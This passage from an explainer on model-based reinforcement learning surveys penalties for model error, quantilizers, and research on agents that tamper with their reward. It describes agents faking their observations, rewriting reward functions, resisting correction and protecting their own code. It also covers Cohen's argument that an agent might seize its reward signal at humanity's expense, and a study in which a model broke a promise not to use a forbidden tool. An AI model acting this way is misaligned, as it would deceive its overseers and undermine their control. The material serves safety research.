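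Ni and colleagues compare published results on the 12 walking and running datasets. On average, RAMBO, which plans against a worst-case model, scores 68.9, MOPO scores 70.3, and VIPO, the best cautious method, scores 83.6. Ni and colleagues' own agent, NEUBAY, averages over the models instead of assuming the worst case, and scores 80.1. It set new records on 7 of 33 datasets across several benchmarks, but scored 28.8 on the ant mazes, where the best model-based method scored 64.9.

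These scores probably make all the methods look better than they would be in use. Researchers usually tune settings such as λ by testing the finished policy in the true environment, which a designer with only recorded data can't do.

### Short simulations from real states

MBPO, the method that MOPO builds on, starts its simulated paths from states in the recorded data and runs each for only a few steps, which limits how far prediction errors can build up. Because the starting states come from all parts of the recorded paths, the agent can still practise situations that arise late in a task.

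Cutting a path short makes the agent rely more on its estimate of the value beyond the cut. If the agent then learns new value estimates from these short paths, an error in the old estimates can carry over into the new ones and grow.

Ni and colleagues found that the length of imagined paths mattered a great deal once they removed the penalty. NEUBAY ends an imagined path when the models' disagreement passes a threshold. When the threshold was the highest disagreement in the data, many paths ran for 64 to 512 steps, and the average score was 80.1. When the threshold was lowered so that a tenth of the recorded steps exceeded it, paths were shorter and the score fell to 22.5, because the value estimates became far too high. Short paths therefore work best with a penalty or some other check on the value estimates.

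Even a short simulation can do harm if the model is wrong at a crucial point. In the hallway example, the agent still failed to learn when it simulated only one step.

### Predicting only reward and value

A model can predict reward and value without predicting every detail, as MuZero's does. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if planning with it gives the same values as planning in the real environment for the policies under consideration. Such a model can ignore details that never affect reward. This should help when a model can't predict every detail accurately, since errors in irrelevant details did no harm in Wang and colleagues' grid.

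A model that predicts only what its current reward depends on is harder to reuse. If a delivery firm begins to reward low emissions, a model that never learned to predict emissions needs more training as well as a new reward function.

The model can also be wrong about reward and value. Talvitie and colleagues observe that these methods still depend heavily on accuracy, even if they define it differently. TD-MPC2, a recent example, learns to predict rewards, values and a compressed next state without reconstructing what the agent observes. In *Dream-MPC*'s tests on eight simulated control tasks, TD-MPC2 averaged 657 out of 1,000 with planning and 367 when it only followed its learned policy, so planning with its predictions clearly helped.

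TD-MPC2's value estimates were less reliable on harder tasks. When it learned to make a simulated dog run, the estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. In another test, a version trained without planning gave nearly the same value to every episode produced by a much stronger policy, probably because it had never encountered such high rewards. Such estimates would do little to guide a planner towards the better behaviour.

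### Repairing the model with human preferences

People can often see that a prediction is physically impossible even if they couldn't do the task themselves. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use such judgements to correct the model. A person compares two short predicted sequences and picks the more realistic one. For single steps, training assumes that the person picks the first with probability

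p₁/(p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the world model gives to the two steps. Suppose the model gives 0.2 to a robot stopping at a wall and 0.6 to it passing through. The formula then predicts a 25% chance that the person picks the first. When the person does pick it, training raises p₁ relative to p₂.

Anyone comparing predicted paths has to judge how realistic they are, not how successful. In one illustration, an impossible path through a wall reaches the goal in three steps, while a possible path takes seven. Someone who judged by success might prefer the impossible path and make the planner's error worse.

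RENEW mainly queries states where the three models in an ensemble disagree. The next table shows what percentage of steps the models predicted correctly in simulated mazes before and after training on 1,600 comparisons.

| Maze size | Before | Comparisons from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
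| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In the puzzle game Sokoban, comparisons from random states made an already trained model worse, while RENEW improved it. But each comparison carries little information. Without targeted questions, a model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 recorded steps.

The evidence is preliminary. A program that knew the true rules answered the questions in place of people, and the environments were small. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's errors and uncertainty, but not whether a planner using the repaired model got more reward. RENEW is also unlikely to select questions that would reveal an error that all the models share.

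### Choosing at random from the better plans

All the defences so far still let the planner pick the highest-scoring plan. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the better plans. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

The designer supplies a fraction q and a trusted distribution D, which gives each plan a probability D(a), where a is the plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by predicted return and keeps plans from the top down until their probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to D. With q = 0.1, it picks a random plan from the best tenth, as measured by D.

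Let c(a) be any cost of a plan that its predicted return leaves out, as long as no cost is negative. The expected cost is then at most 1/q times the expected cost under D. The proof takes two steps. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) is D(a)/q for a plan it keeps and 0 for a plan it drops. If a plan falls across the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all plans gives

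Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's guarantee holds even if nobody knows which plans are costly. It also applies if we define a plan's cost as the amount by which a world model overrates it, counting underrated plans as 0. The quantilizer's average disappointment is then at most 1/q times the average overrating under D.

Suppose D gives equal probability to 1,000 plans, with predicted returns of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. The plan with the highest prediction has a hidden loss of 20,000, and the others have none.

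| q | Average predicted return | Expected hidden cost | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500.5 | 20 | 480.5 |
| 0.2 | 900.5 | 100 | 800.5 |
| 0.1 | 950.5 | 200 | 750.5 |
| 0.01 | 995.5 | 2,000 | −1,004.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 20,000 | −19,000 |

The expected cost equals the limit in every row. The best choice is q = 0.2, but the designer would have to know the hidden cost to find it. A smaller q always has a higher predicted return. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. It also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to build the same limit into new agents it creates.

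If the agent quantilizes each step separately, the limit multiplies across steps. With q = 0.1 over ten steps, a harmful path can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under D. A designer can avoid this by applying the rule to whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* presents a reasonably fast algorithm for a multi-step version of the rule.

The proof also fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of the plans have a hidden gain of 100 and the other half have a hidden loss of 100. The average hidden loss under D is 0, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks a plan with the hidden loss if those plans have the higher predictions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of D has any guarantee.

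The trusted distribution has to be safe on average and contain good plans. Random motor commands might be fairly safe, but if only one in a trillion does anything useful, q has to be about one in a trillion, and the limit on cost grows about a trillionfold. Human behaviour is a more promising source, but it excludes plans that no person would try, including any that are better than what people do.

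Carey tested this idea in three simple games, using hundreds or thousands of human demonstrations in each. The agents had a misleading reward rather than a faulty world model. In one game, a car earned reward for being far to the right, when the aim was to reach the finish quickly. Agents that maximised the misleading reward scored poorly on the true reward in all three games, and the quantilizers did better.

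A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better than plain imitation in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained quantilizers only approximate the rule in the proof, which may explain part of the shortfall.

### Can the planner fool the penalty too?

A penalty is an estimate, so a planner that maximises predicted reward minus a penalty may find plans whose errors the penalty underestimates. Yu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the penalty is at least as large as the model's error at every step, but a designer can rarely check that condition. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that predicted return and predicted uncertainty can both be wrong outside the data. According to *Regularized Offline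 Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), poor estimates of uncertainty often make penalised agents perform worse.

*Dream-MPC* measured how well disagreement between value estimates tracked their actual error on the running dog task. The rank correlation was 0.68 both when the agent followed its learned policy and when it used a standard sampling planner. With the paper's own planner, which penalises disagreement, the correlation was 0.46, so disagreement still carried some information about error. The paper suggests that the correlation was weaker because replanning corrects some errors and because its planner stays closer to the learned policy. The planner could also have been finding errors that the penalty misses, which would weaken the correlation too.

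Caution during training may not last. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative initial training can increase reward hacking when reasoning models later learn from new experience.

A quantilizer is less exposed to this problem because its limit on harm depends only on D and q, which the planner's search can't change. It also works well with a penalty. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally likely under D, and the model overrates 100 of them enough to rank them above all the others. A penalty then pushes 99 of those 100 out of the top tenth. A planner that takes the highest penalised score picks the one that remains, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it only 1% of the time. Without the penalty, the overrated plans would fill the entire top tenth, and the quantilizer would always pick one of them.

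## Does such an agent pursue good outcomes or high scores?

Suppose the delivery firm's computer sends the agent its reward after each trip, and the agent finds a way to make the computer report +10 whether or not the parcel arrives. If the agent's planner adds up the rewards it predicts the computer will send, tampering scores 10 and an ordinary trip by the short route scores 4, so the agent tampers. If the planner instead applies its present scoring rule to the events it predicts, a trip without a delivery scores nothing, whatever the computer reports, so the agent delivers the parcel. Until tampering becomes possible, the two planners choose the same routes.

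### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied idealised agents, modelled on AIXI, that can alter their own inputs. They put a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent sends the box a program, which can rewrite the next observation before the agent receives it.

An agent that maximises its reward signal can program the box to send the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box earns at least P per step on average. Not using it earns at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

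P > 1/(2 − r̄).

For r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is 67%, and for r̄ = 0.9 it is 91%. Exploration can bring P as close to 1 as needed.

Giving the agent a fixed goal doesn't help if the agent relies on its observations to tell whether it has reached the goal. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent earns a single reward when its observations match the goal, and each step of delay halves that reward. If faking the right observations takes 3 steps and reaching the goal takes 10, the agent uses the box once P is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation uses the box to make its observations predictable. Of the four agents they considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from fake observations.

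Ring and Orseau call these results arguments rather than theorems. They also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code, which would end its supply of perfect reward. In a simple case, the reward maximiser's best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. This gives the reward maximiser a reason to protect itself in addition to those that come from a long horizon.

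### Scoring events instead of observations

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes computing the score in two steps. The agent first infers from its observations and actions what is probably true of the world, and then scores that. If h is the record of observations and actions, and z a possible history of the hidden state of the world, the score is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z),

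where the sum runs over all possible z. Suppose the delivery agent covers the depot's camera with a photograph of a delivered parcel. The camera image is now perfect, but the agent's record includes what it did to the camera. If its model gives a 2% chance that the parcel has arrived, and a delivery is worth 10, the score is 0.2.

Hibbard gives the example of a dog owner who believes the dogs are resting in the kitchen, out of sight. The owner cares about the dogs rather than the sight of them, and so has a reason to avoid anything that would give a false impression of how the dogs are.

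Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but no general proof. The designer also has to describe a delivered parcel before the agent has learned its model, and the description must then match something in that model. Errors in the model also make the score wrong. In a separate note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard describes such errors as a much simpler problem than self-delusion, using the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. They are still a serious weakness for a planner, because its search favours plans that the model overrates.

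### Tampering with the scoring rule

An agent may be able to change the scoring rule as well as the observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate problems. In its main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two switches that change the reward for each rock or diamond between −1 and +1.

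| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| It applies its present function, and expects its later actions to follow whatever function it has by then | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| It applies its present function, and plans as if its later actions will follow that function too | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |

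An agent that scores predicted futures with its current reward function has no reason to inflate its reward, but it can have a reason to resist correction. The agent in the last row has no reason to resist correction because it mispredicts its own later behaviour. Such a misprediction would usually be a planning mistake, but here the designer builds it in deliberately. The drawback is that the agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

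Everitt and colleagues derive these incentives from causal diagrams. They assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has later. For the agent in the middle row, they also assume that the function carries no information about what will happen next. These assumptions can fail. For example, if other parties can read the agent's reward function, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

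In another version of the example, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues have the reward function take the agent's beliefs as input instead of its observations, which is close to Hibbard's remedy. This works only if the function interprets those beliefs correctly and observations sometimes reveal real progress. With all of these designs, the designer still has to decide which outcomes to reward.

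### When the agent has to learn what earns reward

Often nobody can write down a rule for success, so the agent has to infer what counts as success from its reward. In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind, planning over the long term, would take control of its reward signal, with fatal results for humanity. Cohen defends the premises in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022).

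The argument starts from two hypotheses that fit the agent's experience equally well. For a chess agent, reward might come from winning games or from a computer memory cell that records who won. The hypotheses differ only in what they predict if someone changes the cell, so the agent can test them by changing it. If reward comes from the cell, the agent gains by controlling it, and then by removing anything that might interfere, including people.

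The experiment is worthwhile only if the horizon is long enough. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.9 per step, controlling the signal would earn 1, and testing means giving up one step's reward. If the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely and can take control straight after the test, the expected gain from testing is 0.5 × 0.1 × (h − 1) over h steps. This exceeds the 0.9 given up once h reaches 20. If the agent gives the memory-cell hypothesis only a 10% chance, h has to reach 92.

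The conclusion rests on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
- It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that reward depends on the physical signal.
- An experiment to separate the hypotheses is possible and cheap.
- If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
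- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

Some of these assumptions fail in particular settings. Cohen thinks that an agent that has only ever seen chess boards would probably assume that reward comes from winning, since that is the simpler hypothesis. With a short horizon, the experiment gives up much of the total reward the agent counts, and physical isolation could keep the agent from reaching the signal. Still, Cohen's optimistic estimate is only a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails for every dangerously capable agent built without attention to the argument. Both this figure and the 39% chance of catastrophe it contributes to are personal judgements.

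Cohen also rejects part of Everitt and colleagues' analysis. In Cohen's view, their remedy for false inputs works only in a known environment, for which the designer would have to write an accurate world model by hand. Cohen doesn't consider tampering with the reward function a problem for planners, because a planner that already knows the function has no need to model it as part of the world, so none of its plans would involve changing it.

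### Plans that fool the scorer

A plan can also get a false score without any tampering. In one thought experiment, a mother wants her two children to take school seriously. One child values working hard and behaving well. The other values only doing what their mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, and predicts her ratings with a mental model of her.

At first the two children behave alike. As the second child gets to know the mother better, the child learns that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves being near the teacher. Much later, this child finds that the imagined mother gives a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, to a plan to draw certain symbols on a blackboard with head tilted at 63 degrees. The first child has no reason to look for such a plan.

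On this view, an agent that searches all possible plans for the highest score resembles the second child. The scorer needn't be a person and can be part of the planner itself. If the agent scores plans by how many diamonds there will be in 100 years, the winning plan may produce diamonds only briefly, when they are counted, or have results that the model badly mispredicts. If people judge the plans, the winning plan may be one that confuses them. Simple goals are no safer than complicated ones, because the problem comes from how the agent searches. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimated score should already expect some disappointment, but one that understands its scorer can also look for errors deliberately instead of finding them by chance.

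### Does the contrast hold for a planner?

The first child also has to compare plans, and any comparison can go wrong. Suppose a robot values diamonds, but its learned idea of a diamond includes imitations. It will fill the warehouse with imitations. The robot hasn't fooled anyone, but its owner is no better off than if it had fooled a scorer. Critics of the thought experiment conclude that the first child avoids the problem only because it is assumed to have the right values.

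A defender can answer that the children act differently when they suspect an error. A child who values hard work has a reason to discard a plan that only seems to involve hard work, and to avoid the kind of thinking that produces such plans. The child who values the rating has no such reason, because to that child a mistaken high rating is as good as a deserved one.

The difference between pursuing good outcomes and pursuing high scores is hard to find in the planners described so far. They score each plan and choose the one with the highest score, without a further step to check whether the score is right. A penalty for uncertainty is a crude version of that check, but the planner maximises the penalised score too. So for these agents, the difference seems to depend on what the score measures and how well.

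Another reply is that real agents never search all plans. Someone choosing among three research projects may overrate one, but probably not by much. Limited search helps, and a quantilizer limits how strongly an agent can favour overrated plans. But a search can do harm without being enormous. In the two-room navigation test, success was already falling within 30 rounds. The number of plans searched can also understate the risk, because an agent that knows its scorer's weaknesses might need to consider only one plan to exploit them.

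### Is reward what trained agents pursue?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people often misunderstand what reward does in training. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. The robot may come to recognise rubbish and steer towards bins. If it later learns that the button delivers reward, it won't necessarily try to press it, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek reward. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

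To the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in bins. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible.

In September 2023 Turner added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network directly so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The essay says its main lessons probably apply more widely, though it describes AIXI as a reward maximiser.

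Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. If an agent has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each, it must use the score to work out what counts as success and then try to raise its score. Once it has learned this strategy, the agent may use it on other tasks.

A more direct reply is that planners are an exception to Turner's argument. AlphaZero searches ahead through possible moves, and a built-in rule scores the games it wins and loses. Reward shapes such an agent in training, and the agent also uses reward, or an estimate of it, in every decision. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero pursues a reward signal, because AlphaZero applies a fixed rule to predicted board positions and no chess move can change that rule. Dreamer 4 is harder to classify because it plans only during training, so Turner's argument may partly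 apply to it.

### Would a better reward function solve the problem?

If planners do maximise their scores, their behaviour depends heavily on the reward function. One pessimistic view is that nearly every known reward function would make a sufficiently capable agent of this kind ruthless, meaning indifferent to people except where they affect its reward. Textbooks contain hundreds of pages on how to maximise reward but only a few paragraphs on what to reward.

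A designer can penalise only the lies that someone detects. Suppose an honest report earns a reward of 2, while a false one earns 5 but loses 10 if anyone discovers it. Lying has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of discovery is below 30%. The agent can therefore gain either by telling the truth or by making its lies harder to detect, and the penalty does not favour honesty over concealment.

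Yann LeCun's 2022 design for autonomous machines includes a planner that looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of the cost is learned and part is hard-wired, and LeCun would make the hard-wired part unchangeable to keep the machine from drifting into bad behaviour. This would stop the agent from rewriting that part of its scoring rule, but the rule could still be a bad one, and the agent might still satisfy it by feeding false inputs to the sensors that the rule depends on.

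The case for ruthlessness does not rule out a good reward function. Human brains also seem to learn from built-in rewards, and people often show compassion and follow norms. Nobody yet knows which rewards produce this behavior in people, or whether something similar would work in a machine.

### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have tested whether language models act on beliefs about what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) consider a model more reward-seeking the more its behaviour changes when they change its beliefs about a grader's preferences. In one case, they asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered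 4.

A model may distrust claims in a prompt, so the main experiments changed its beliefs through further training. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's texts, graders prefer one coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The second copy's texts swap these preferences. If the first copy used the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy used it in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences helps rule out the simpler explanation that the model follows the grader's preference because it assumes the user shares it.

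Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. When the conflict in the articles was between two other authorities, the gap stayed small. The later version's honesty also depended far more than the earlier version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

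Models with known tendencies provided a check on the method. For a model that another group had trained to exploit its rewards, the average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second such model changed much less, consistent with that group's own view that it had picked up the habit only weakly. Three models trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each showed the expected preference on short programming tasks.

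If Turner's essay is read as claiming that trained models ignore reward, these results count against it, though Turner allowed that reward could become a secondary motive. The results don't show why a model follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake or use approval to protect some other aim, and the measure doesn't distinguish these motives.

The results are only indirect evidence about agents that plan explicitly. The test resembles the rat experiments with unwanted food because, in both, researchers change what an action is expected to bring and check whether behaviour changes. But a language model can respond to such a change without simulating paths or adding up their rewards. An engineer can read an explicit planner's code to see which number it maximises. But if a neural network supplies that number, only tests of the network's behaviour or internal workings can show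 what it has learned to measure.
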